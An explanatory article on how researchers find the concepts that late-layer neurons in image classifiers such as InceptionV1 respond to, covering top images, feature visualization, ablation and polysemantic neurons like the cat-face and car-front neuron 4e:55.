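# Unexpected concepts in the late-layer neurons of image classifiers

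## What a late-layer neuron is and how its concept is found

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs rather than from rules written by a programmer. Each network contains thousands of small computing elements called neurons. Researchers who examined them one at a time found that many of the neurons near the output respond to a recognisable kind of thing, such as dog heads, wheels or beds. Others respond to things the list of categories wouldn't suggest, such as both cat faces and the fronts of cars, or the grass in the background of a picture rather than whatever is in front of it.

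Many of these networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and usually on the subset used in an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in use from 2012, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 for testing networks on pictures outside the training set. The organisers gathered candidates from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one contained the object, telling them to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects. Each photograph has only one label, whatever else is in it, and the label doesn't show which pixels it refers to. The list of classes is also lopsided, since 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds.

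### From pixels to a class score

Each layer of a network computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has an activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. For another neuron, with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, the total is −3.018, so the activation is zero.

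Most work on this subject studies convolutional networks, where a neuron is a small filter that the network applies with the same weights at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations. Researchers use "neuron", "unit" and "channel" more or less interchangeably for such a filter, though some reserve "neuron" for a single position in the grid.

Researchers have studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, more thoroughly than any other network. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It is 22 layers deep, and most of that depth lies in nine blocks named 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. Researchers treat each block as one layer. Together the nine blocks have 5,488 neurons. Layer 4d has 528 neurons, each with a 14 by 14 grid of positions, and layer 5b, the last, has 1,024, each with a 7 by 7 grid. The label 4e:55 means neuron 55 of layer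 4e.

Why do neurons respond to larger and more object-like things as one goes deeper? Part of the answer is geometry. A neuron in the first layer receives only a few pixels, a neuron in the second receives several first-layer outputs and so covers a wider patch, and so on. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width $r$ of the patch that can affect one output after $L$ layers:

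$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (f_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $f_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the number of positions the filters of layer $i$ move at each step. Three layers of 3-wide filters that move one position at a time cover 7 pixels. If the filters of the first two layers move two positions at a time, the three layers cover 15. Complete networks cover much more, with 195 pixels in one version of AlexNet, a design from 2012, and 699 in Inception v2, the successor of InceptionV1. The images that InceptionV1 takes in are only 224 pixels wide. These widths overstate what a neuron depends on, because pixels near the middle of the patch have more routes to the neuron than those at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that the region with substantial influence is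 only a fraction of the theoretical one.

A wide view makes an object-sized concept possible, but it doesn't make one necessary. The pressure toward objects comes from the other end of the network, where the final step is very simple. In InceptionV1 the network averages each layer-5b neuron's grid down to one number, and every class score is a weighted sum of those 1,024 averages:

$$\text{logit}_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k$$

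In this formula, $a_k$ is the averaged activation of neuron $k$, $w_{ck}$ is the weight that connects it to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. The raw score is called the logit. The softmax function turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "crab" adds 1.5 to the crab logit. This multiplies the odds of "crab" against any class to which the neuron has zero weight by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

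In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) use the same sum, but with totals over the grid instead of averages and without the constant, which they found made almost no difference. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, they could also sum over neurons first, separately at each position, to map where in the photograph the evidence for a class lies.

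The last layer can only add up its inputs, so those inputs must already help separate the classes. A slanted edge does little to help because it appears in nearly every photograph, while a snout rules out most classes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus found that neurons in an AlexNet-type network respond to more distinctive features in later layers. The second layer had neurons for corners and combinations of edge and colour; the third, for text and textures such as mesh; the fourth, for dog faces and birds' legs; and the fifth, for entire objects such as keyboards and dogs in various poses.

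The formula also shows that a neuron in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, can affect every class, because it has 1,000 outgoing weights, one for each class. A neuron that responds to floppy ears can raise the scores of dozens of dog breeds while lowering those of cats and lorries. No one specifies what a neuron should detect. Training starts from random weights. For each photograph, the training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the correct label, then shifts all the weights slightly to make that label more probable. A neuron ends up with whatever pattern of response helped to lower the error, and researchers have to find out afterwards what that pattern is.

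### Top images

The simplest way to find a neuron's concept is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Zeiler and Fergus did this using the nine image patches that most strongly activated each neuron they showed, and nearly all researchers since have started the same way. Because the method uses real photographs, it shows what the neuron responds to in ordinary use. It can also reveal that the neuron responds to a second kind of thing the researcher didn't expect.

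When several things appear together in the top images, those images can't show which one causes the neuron to respond. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a dog and a tennis ball. If every top image contains both, the neuron may respond to the dog, to the ball, or only to the two together. More photographs from the same source may not help, because the two may appear together there as well. The same ambiguity applies to the properties of a single object. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) remark that researchers have trouble even stating the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object, and some sceptics hold that networks rely mainly or only on texture.

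Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. At each position, they recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer neuron that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. The activation fell when the square hid the dog's face, so the neuron's response depended on the dog. When the face was hidden and the ball was in view, the network's most probable label changed to "tennis ball". This method tests one photograph at a time, and it shows which region matters but not whether the neuron responds to that region's shape, fur or colour.

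A second photograph from the same experiment shows that a neuron can be very active and have little to do with the classifier's answer. The most active fifth-layer neuron responded to lettering on the side of a car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

### Feature visualization

Instead of searching among existing photographs, a researcher can build an image that the neuron responds to. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who looked for the input that maximises a neuron's activation while the overall size of the input stays fixed:

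$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} a_k(x)$$

The network's weights stay fixed and only the image $x$ changes. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would raise the activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The target can be the neuron at one position, the neuron over its whole grid, or a class logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) got better images from logits than from class probabilities, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is to make the other classes less likely.

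Naive optimisation produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. Very few possible arrangements of pixels are photographs, and training has constrained the network's behaviour only on photographs, so the optimisation drifts towards images that aren't photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connect the noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They say that nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but that layers which skip positions or pool neighbouring ones contribute by creating a checkerboard pattern in the calculated pixel changes.

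The remedy is regularization, meaning any extra condition that keeps the image closer to a natural one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sort the methods into three families:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They suppress the noise, but they suppress genuine sharp edges along with it.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid gains nothing on average, whereas a snout is still a snout four pixels to the left.
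- Learned priors use a second network, trained to produce realistic images, and search only among its products. The pictures are the most lifelike of all. The trouble is that one can no longer tell which parts come from the neuron under study and which from the second network.

They made each of their own pictures in 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5 per cent. They adjusted the image's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours rather than its individual pixels. This visibly improved the results, but they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or led it to different images.

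The method's main strength is that it is causal. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the neuron's activation or because the regularization put it there, so a neuron that responds only to dogs should produce a dog without a ball. The main weakness is that one optimised image shows one extreme case, and if a neuron has several kinds of trigger, the image may reveal only the strongest. The same researchers tried to address this by generating several images together and rewarding differences between them. *Learned Features* also warns of an "illusion of interpretability", in which a striking picture persuades people that they have understood a neuron when they haven't.

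Making these pictures used to be tedious. OpenAI's Microscope, a public website, has visualizations of every neuron in several commonly studied vision models and gives each neuron its own address. OpenAI says this cut the time it takes to look into a neuron from minutes to seconds. The site also made it clear which neuron of which network a claim was about, which had been confusing when five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

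### Synthetic images and weights

Olah and colleagues list seven tests for a claim about what a neuron detects, starting with feature visualization and top images. They used all seven on neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. Two of the remaining five tests use images that the experimenter controls. In one, they drew artificial curves with varying orientation, curvature and background, and found that each neuron responded only to curves near its own orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. In the other, which they call joint tuning, they rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron. As that neuron's activation faded, the neuron for the next orientation became active.

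Controlled images break up the correlations that make top images ambiguous, since the experimenter can show the dog without the ball. They are harder to make for late layers, because nobody can draw a dog's head from a formula. For a dog-head neuron, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles. Controlled images also test only what the experimenter thought to vary, which is a serious limit when nobody expected the concept.

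The other three tests concern the weights. A researcher can read the incoming weights to see what a neuron is built from, read the outgoing weights to see which later neurons use it, and set the weights of a replacement by hand, according to the theory, to see whether it behaves like the original. Olah and colleagues did all three for curves. Their best example for late layers is a car neuron in layer 4c, whose incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope illustrates the site's purpose with a similar claim, that 4c:447 is a car detector built from the wheel detector 4b:373 and the window detector 4b:237. Anyone can look up the three neurons to check this claim. In the penultimate layer, the outgoing weights are the $w_{ck}$ of the formula above, so a researcher can list the classes that a neuron supports.

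Weights don't depend on which photographs someone happened to collect, but interpreting them requires knowing what the neurons at the other end detect. This is harder when neurons have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings. Many small weights also remain unexplained. Olah and colleagues concede that a neuron could pass all seven tests and still respond to some rare second stimulus. That possibility matters little for a curve detector, but it deserves more attention than they give it for late-layer neurons, which do sometimes have mixed responses.

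### Ablation

All of these methods concern what makes a neuron respond. Ablation tests what the network does with that response. The researcher fixes the neuron's activation at zero or at its average and measures which of the network's answers get worse.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single neurons from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. The images that most activated one neuron in its last convolutional layer were full of beds. Removing that neuron lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In a second network, trained on ImageNet, a neuron for trade signs on a white background mattered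 for recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, presumably because all three tend to carry lettering.

Earlier work had found that neurons tuned to a single class are no more important than others, and suggested that studying them might therefore mislead. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding about importance for overall accuracy, but their results show that the average hides large losses in single classes. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, or more than 20 of its 200 test photographs. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes inflates the smaller losses somewhat, but chance doesn't produce a drop of 50 points.

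No class depends on a single neuron, though. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. So a small effect from removing one neuron may only mean that other neurons have the same function. Ablation also doesn't identify a neuron's concept, because removing a neuron for pillows, or for crumpled white cloth, could reduce accuracy on hostels and bedrooms in much the same way as removing a neuron for beds.

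### What makes a concept unexpected

Olah and colleagues eventually found simple explanations for many neurons that had baffled them, so whether a concept is unexpected depends partly on the observer. The term "unexpected concept" covers four rather different situations.

A neuron may respond to things that look alike but that people put in different categories. Neuron 4a:143 of InceptionV1, for example, responds to dog fur and to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. In this case the images share a property, and someone who names it correctly should be able to predict which new images will activate the neuron.

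The things a neuron responds to may also have no common property. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and its visualizations contain whiskers and shiny bonnets as separate items. The distinction between this case and the spoon is less certain than it seems, because there may be a shared property that no one has found.

A concept can also be ordinary but absent from the labels. The place-sorting network had labels for bedrooms and hostels but none for beds. Training still produced a bed detector, because detecting beds helps to tell a bedroom from a kitchen.

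Finally, a neuron may respond to the background rather than the object. Zeiler and Fergus found a fifth-layer neuron for which the nine image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common. When they traced its activation back through the layers to the pixels responsible, they found that it was responding to the grass behind the subjects. Grass is decent evidence for classes that are often photographed on lawns, but a researcher who looked only at the foreground objects would have missed what the patches shared.

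## Balls, lemons and sombreros: neurons that group things that look alike

Neuron 9 of layer 5a in InceptionV1 responds to balls. Golf balls, tennis balls, footballs and baseballs all activate it, although they differ in size, colour and surface and appear in different settings. ImageNet has a separate class for each but no class for balls in general, so the network learned the grouping without a label for it.

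### Several balls from one neuron

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this neuron in *Feature Visualization* to show why it helps to optimise several images together. A single optimised image couldn't show whether the neuron responds to one kind of ball or to many. They added a diversity term that lowers the score when the images resemble one another.

To compare images, they first compute a table for each one, called a Gram matrix, from the activations of a layer:

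$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\, a_j(x,y)$$

Here $a_i(x,y)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at one position of the grid. An entry is large when neurons $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same positions. Because the sum runs over the whole grid, the table records which neurons are active together but not where in the image this happens. They borrowed the idea from programs that transfer the style of a painting to a photograph. The diversity term then compares every image $m$ with every other image $n$:

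$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m} \frac{\text{vec}(G_m)\cdot \text{vec}(G_n)}{\lVert \text{vec}(G_m)\rVert\;\lVert \text{vec}(G_n)\rVert}$$

The symbol "vec" turns the table into one long list, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists. Since activations are never negative, the similarity ranges from 0, when the two images have no active entries in common, to 1, when the lists are proportional.

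Consider a made-up layer with only two neurons, one for stitching and one for dimples. An image with stitching at an activation of 2 has the list (4, 0, 0, 0), and an image with dimples at an activation of 3 has the list (0, 0, 0, 9). Their similarity is 0, so the pair adds no penalty. Two images with the same stitching in opposite corners have identical lists and a similarity of 1. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the term is −2. Replacing one baseball with a golf ball therefore improves the score, while moving it to another corner doesn't.

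The complete objective is the neuron's activation, summed over all the images, plus $\lambda\, C_{\text{diversity}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the diversity term. A typical run for the ball neuron optimises four images with $\lambda = 100$. The images can differ only in ways that still activate the neuron, and in this case they showed several types of ball.

The three researchers acknowledged faults in the method. The diversity term can add things unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes. It can also divide the possibilities unnaturally. Ideally, one image would show footballs and another golf or tennis balls, but the term doesn't require this separation, because a blend of two kinds of ball also counts as different from a blend of two others.

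The top images are photographs, in which each ball is of one kind, so they show which kinds really activate the neuron and which appear only because of the optimisation. The optimised images help to rule out things that often appear alongside balls, such as grass or players' hands.

The same procedure changed the interpretation of neuron 4a:143, the one that responds to dog fur and to a spoon. Plain optimisation gave an image with two eyes and edges that curved downwards, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but the fur texture remained constant. The neuron should therefore also respond to fur-like things that aren't dogs, and photographs, including one of the spoon, supported this prediction.

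Researchers had already tried other ways of getting varied images. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the optimisation starts from the average of a cluster of similar training photographs, so different clusters lead to different pictures. For the "bell pepper" output neuron, this produced peppers of several colours, singly and in groups, and for "pool table" it produced close-ups of balls on green felt as well as whole tables in dark rooms. The network was most confident that some of the pictures for "grocery store" showed a custard apple or a fig. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this approach had limited success. They thought that clusters of real photographs separate the kinds more naturally but may be less help in predicting how a network behaves on other data. *VITAL* (2025) includes examples in which an earlier method yields one mixed picture for a neuron and the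 new method yields a separate picture for each concept.

Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that explaining a network requires finding out what its neurons mean in human terms. They consider the ball neuron a compelling case because it comes close to the everyday category "sports ball", even though such balls vary in appearance. But they call it a particularly favourable example and think that neurons with a clear meaning are the exception.

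The "sports ball" reading goes a little further than the evidence. It defines the category by use, but the pictures fit a category defined by looks equally well, such as round objects with a regular surface pattern. To separate the two, one could test the neuron on round things that aren't for sport, such as oranges and globes, and on a rugby ball, which is for sport but isn't round. Neither work reports such a test. I think the visual reading is more likely than it would be if the neuron also responded to rackets and goalposts, but that is a guess.

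### Sombreros, satellite dishes and turtle shells

The ball neuron is one of thousands in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which has a picture for every neuron from layer 3a to layer 5b and a short comment on each layer. According to these comments, layers 3a and 3b contain textures. Layer 4a has parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes, and 4b has a detector for billiard balls. Layer 4c has palm trees, wheels and dogs on leashes, and *Feature Visualization* recommends it as the best place to start exploring. Layer 4d has snouts of particular kinds of animal, and is where neurons that react to several unrelated things begin to appear.

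The oddest groupings are in layer 4e. One neuron responds to sombreros and satellite dishes, another to turtle shells and fretted instruments such as guitars, and a third to the textures of ice cream, bread and cauliflower. According to the appendix, the different things a 4e neuron responds to usually still look alike, but it includes no description of the resemblance.

The likeness between a sombrero and a satellite dish is easy to guess, since both are wide, shallow discs with something sticking up in the middle. The ice cream, bread and cauliflower all have pale, lumpy surfaces. The likeness between a turtle shell and a guitar is harder to guess. Both have a rounded body, but lines also cross the plates of the shell and the neck of the guitar at regular intervals, and either property could be the relevant one. These are guesses from a pair of names. Testing them would require showing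 the neuron a rounded body without lines and a flat grid without a body.

In layer 5a, the pictures become harder to interpret, but the concepts are often quite specific. The appendix gives candles, brass instruments and traffic lights as examples alongside the balls. According to the appendix, the pictures in layer 5b are mostly "nonsensical collages", and the neurons no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. This is surprising at first, since 5b feeds the class scores and one might expect its neurons to be the most object-like.

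A later paper, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), suggests that the verdict applies more to single neurons than to the layer. The researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They arranged the records so that similar ones lay close together, averaged those in each small area, and made an optimised image for each average. The images for layer 5b included recognisable bowls and cups. Sand and water, separate in layer 4c, had merged into a single image that supported the class "sandbar".

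So the concepts in 5b are easier to recognise in combinations of neurons than in single neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an average over many photographs tends to look cleaner than one neuron's extreme case. But the result is consistent with how the last layer works, because it sums the neurons' activations and no single neuron has to be intelligible.

### A volleyball net in another network

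All of these neurons belong to InceptionV1. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and others say they chose that network partly because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, for reasons they were still investigating. This raises the question of whether other networks have similar neurons.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two classifiers from a later family with 18 and 50 layers, both trained on ImageNet. The researchers took photographs that the networks classified as volleyball, cut them into patches, and grouped the patches by the patterns of activation they produced. One group in ResNet-50 contained players in action, especially with hands and arms near or above the net. The researchers then tried to use ResNet-18's activations to predict how strongly each patch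 belonged to this group. The predictions were too high for balls high in the air and for close-ups of nets and grids.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the six ResNet-18 neurons that contributed most to the prediction. Neuron 297 responded to close-ups of nets with hands or arms in view. Neuron 340 responded to athletes in indoor gyms, especially their lower bodies. Neuron 465 responded to the edges between a volleyball net and the background, but also to some other grid-like textures, which they say it "seems to mistake" for nets.

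Calling this a mistake assumes that the neuron is for detecting nets. We could just as well call it a detector for fine grids, with the volleyball net as the most common example in these photographs, and then it isn't making a mistake. Only a grid detector should also respond to a wire fence or a tiled wall. Kondapaneni and colleagues inspected photographs but didn't test the neuron with images of their own, so we can't tell from their evidence which description is right.

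The same neuron also responds to volleyballs high in the air, which don't look like a grid. Perhaps a net is usually near such a ball, or perhaps the neuron is polysemantic, with two unrelated triggers. So even a neuron with an apparently simple visual theme may respond to something that doesn't fit it.

### A constructed example: the tennis ball and the lemon

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron whose top images are nearly all tennis balls, with a few lemons among them. There doesn't seem to be any published account of such a neuron, so this example and its activations are invented. The example is useful because the possible explanations are easy to tell apart.

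The grouping is plausible. In the atlas for layer 4c of InceptionV1, round foods and fruit lie together, arranged mostly by colour, and support classes such as lemon, orange and fig. Kondapaneni and colleagues also found concepts that combined colour and object in a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of birds. One grouped pictures of orange cars and another grouped yellow cars, although these concepts were patterns over many neurons, not single neurons.

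There are three obvious hypotheses about the tennis-ball neuron:

- **Tennis balls only.** The neuron detects tennis balls, perhaps by their felt and curved seam, and the lemons are accidents.
- **Yellow-green and round.** The neuron detects a combination of colour and shape that tennis balls and lemons both have.
- **Two separate causes.** The neuron receives input from a tennis-ball detector and from a lemon detector, and either is enough to activate it.

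The top images fit the second and third hypotheses, and even "tennis balls only" if there are few lemons. To decide between the hypotheses, the researcher makes new images by changing one property at a time. The table gives the invented activations and the predictions of each hypothesis.

| Image | Invented activation | Tennis balls only | Yellow-green and round | Two separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
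| Tennis ball | 9 | high | high | high |
| Lemon | 7 | near zero | high | high |
| The same ball in blue | 3 | fairly high, as felt and seam remain | low | high, if the ball detector uses felt and seam |
| The same lemon in blue | 2 | near zero | low | high, if the lemon detector uses shape and rind |
| Yellow cube | 1 | near zero | low | near zero |

The lemon's activation of 7 is strong evidence against the idea that the neuron responds only to tennis balls. The blue ball is also evidence against it, because the activation falls by two thirds even though the felt and the seam are still there. The yellow cube shows that colour isn't enough by itself, and the blue ball shows that roundness isn't either.

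It is harder to exclude the possibility that the neuron combines two separate detectors, one for the ball and one for the lemon. Both might depend on colour, in which case both blue objects would give low activations. But recolouring lowers the ball's activation by 67 per cent and the lemon's by 71 per cent. A single shared ingredient explains why the drops are so similar, whereas with two detectors the similarity would be a coincidence. A better test would be a plain yellow-green sphere with no felt, seam or rind. The neuron should respond strongly to it if it detects colour and shape together, but weakly if it combines two detectors that each depend on details of their own object.

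Colour and shape together also raise the activation by more than the sum of their separate effects. If each added a fixed, positive amount, the yellow ball's activation would be at most 4, the sum of the activations for the blue ball (3) and the yellow cube (1), but it is 9. Most neurons add a constant to their weighted sum and then replace negative totals with zero. A negative constant therefore acts as a threshold, which can produce this effect.

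Suppose the ball's colour contributes 6, its shape contributes 8, and the constant is −5. The yellow ball gives 6 + 8 − 5 = 9, the blue ball 8 − 5 = 3, and a cube of the same yellow 6 − 5 = 1. A blue cube would give −5, which becomes zero. If the lemon's colour contributes 5 and its shape 7, the yellow lemon gives 7 and the blue lemon 2. The example shows that one neuron can detect a conjunction, meaning two properties together, using only addition and a threshold. It isn't evidence for the hypothesis, because five adjustable numbers can fit almost any five activations.

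Some automatic methods also compare strong responses with weak ones. In *LINE* (2026), a language model proposes concepts for a neuron, and the method scores each concept by how strongly its images activate the neuron. The language model must then name, in one to three words, what the high-scoring concepts share and the low-scoring ones lack. For the invented neuron, "yellow-green sphere" would be a good answer. But if nobody had tested a blue ball, "tennis ball" or "sports ball" might seem just as good, because the comparison can rule out only what has been tested.

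A short label can be correct and still leave out part of what a neuron does. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of InceptionV1's several floppy-ear detectors, which differ slightly in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to. The network may also learn categories that no language has a word for.

### Explaining the lemon by its nearest tennis ball

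Another way to explain why the neuron responds to a lemon is to find the tennis ball most similar to it in the features the neuron responds to, and then identify the features they share. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) developed a method of this kind for neurons in macaque brains, to find out why some regions that respond mainly to bodies also respond to certain objects.

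They began by running pictures of bodies through an artificial network, a ResNet-50, and finding the weights $w$ that best predicted a recorded response from the network's features. Given an object that activated the same recording site, they then looked for the most similar picture of a body, using this measure:

$$s(x_1,x_2) = \frac{(a_1 \odot w)\cdot(a_2 \odot w)}{\lVert a_1 \odot w\rVert\;\lVert a_2 \odot w\rVert}$$

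Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the features of the two pictures, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. This is cosine similarity again, but features that don't affect the response have a weight near zero, so they contribute little to the score. Finally, the method traces the shared, relevant features back to the pixels and highlights them in both pictures.

The researchers used 475 images of a computer-generated macaque as the bodies and drew the objects from a set of 6,857. Weights fitted only to the responses to bodies also predicted the responses to objects better than chance, which suggests that the same visual features produce both. The highlighted parts of the objects tended to resemble parts of a macaque's body.

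Lappe and colleagues say that their method also suits artificial vision systems. For the invented neuron, the researcher would fit the weights on tennis balls alone and see whether they predict the response to lemons. Accurate predictions would suggest that the neuron responds to a combination of colour and shape that both objects share, rather than to each object for a separate reason. Fitting may not be necessary, because the researcher can read an artificial neuron's incoming weights directly and check whether the same inputs activate it in both photographs. If tennis balls are always yellow-green in the fitting data, the weights can't show how much the colour matters, so the researcher still needs the recoloured images.

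### From a yellow sphere to a class score

The neuron's response to a lemon can make the network more likely to answer "tennis ball". Suppose the neuron is in layer 5b, the activations in the table are averages over its grid, and its weight to the class "tennis ball" is 0.3, another invented number. A photograph of a tennis ball then adds 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to the tennis-ball logit, and a photograph of a lemon adds 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. By itself, the lemon's contribution multiplies the odds of "tennis ball" by $e^{2.1}$, or about 8, against any class to which the neuron has zero weight.

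This calculation is exact only for layer 5b. A neuron in 5a, such as the ball neuron, affects the logits through another layer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates its effect by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the logit rises with small increases in that activation. The estimate can be wrong when one neuron's effect depends on the activations of others.

The neuron may also have a weight of 0.3 to "lemon", which would make the lemon's 2.1 points less damaging than they look. It would then add 2.1 to both logits, leaving the odds between the two classes unchanged and making both more likely relative to lorries, dogs and most other classes.

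Other neurons can then separate lemons from tennis balls. For example, a neuron that responds to pitted rind might have an activation of 5 for the lemon and weights of −0.6 to "tennis ball" and 0.5 to "lemon". It would lower the tennis-ball logit by 3.0 and raise the lemon logit by 2.5. Together, the two neurons would contribute −0.9 to "tennis ball" and 4.6 to "lemon", a difference of 5.5, which corresponds to odds of about 245 to 1 in favour of the lemon.

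InceptionV1 does combine evidence in roughly this way. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives the example of "fireboat", a class that windows, cranes and water all support in layer 4d. The windows alone support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water has to help raise the score for "fireboat" above the score for "streetcar".

The network can also keep colour and shape in separate neurons. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes four neurons in a middle layer of the same network that help it identify strawberries. One detects red objects, two detect dots and bumps, and the fourth detects natural objects with a triangular outline. Photographs of unripe strawberries and black-and-white photographs of strawberries don't activate the neuron for red, and the network often misclassifies them, even though the neurons for dots and shape can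 still respond.

Correction can also fail when something in the image adds evidence for the wrong class. Adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph can change InceptionV1's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Presumably some of the neurons that support "great white shark" also respond to some feature of a baseball, and the evidence from the rest of the photograph doesn't outweigh theirs.

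### Why training leaves the lemon in

If the neuron's response to lemons is a nuisance, one might expect training to remove it. The reason it may not can be seen from the size of the corrections that training makes. The usual measure of error, $E$, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Its rate of change with respect to the weight from neuron $k$ to class $c$ is

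$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ck}} = (p_c - y_c)\, a_k$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Training changes each weight in proportion to this number, in the direction that lowers the error.

Early in training, the network might give a photograph of a lemon a probability of 0.5 for "tennis ball". The neuron's activation is 7, so the rate for the tennis-ball weight is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, and the weight changes substantially. Later, when the rind neuron has developed and the probability has fallen to 0.001, the rate is 0.007, which is 500 times smaller. The neuron's activation for the lemon is still 7, but it now causes almost no error. The signal that would change the neuron's incoming weights shrinks in the same way, because it is a sum of the same differences $p_c - y_c$, each multiplied by an outgoing weight.

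Responding to things that look alike also makes a neuron useful for more classes. A neuron that responded only to tennis balls would not help classify photographs of the other 999 classes. One that responds to round, yellow-green things can help identify tennis balls, lemons and perhaps some other fruit, while other neurons help tell them apart. Backgrounds also help, since a tennis court is good evidence against a lemon.

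All of this depends on the photographs used for training. If they rarely show tennis balls in fruit bowls, the network can do well without learning to find a tennis ball among lemons. It might then fail on a photograph of that scene, even if it rarely confuses the two classes on ImageNet.

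## Cat faces and car fronts: a neuron with unrelated meanings

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No one has found a description that covers all three, whereas a sombrero and a satellite dish, for example, are both shallow discs. Olah and colleagues use the neuron as their main example of a polysemantic neuron.

Olah and colleagues call a neuron multifaceted if it has more than one kind of trigger, and polysemantic only if those triggers are unrelated. In InceptionV1, some neurons detect dog heads that face left, others detect dog heads that face right, and a later neuron responds to both. Because its triggers are related, the later neuron is multifaceted but not polysemantic. The same is true of the ball neuron.

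The idea that one neuron might represent several features is older than these networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it back at least to a 1981 paper by Hinton and notes that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon "mixed selectivity".

### Do cat faces and car fronts have something in common?

A neuron might respond to both cat faces and car fronts because the front of a car looks a little like a face, with headlights for eyes and a grille for a mouth. The neuron could be detecting two bright round things above a horizontal bar.

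Olah and colleagues reject explanations of this kind because feature visualization produces optimised images containing a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the neuron needed only a face-like layout, whiskers and fur would not raise its activation, and nothing in the optimisation would favour them. The legs also count against the face theory, since they have neither eyes nor anything like headlights.

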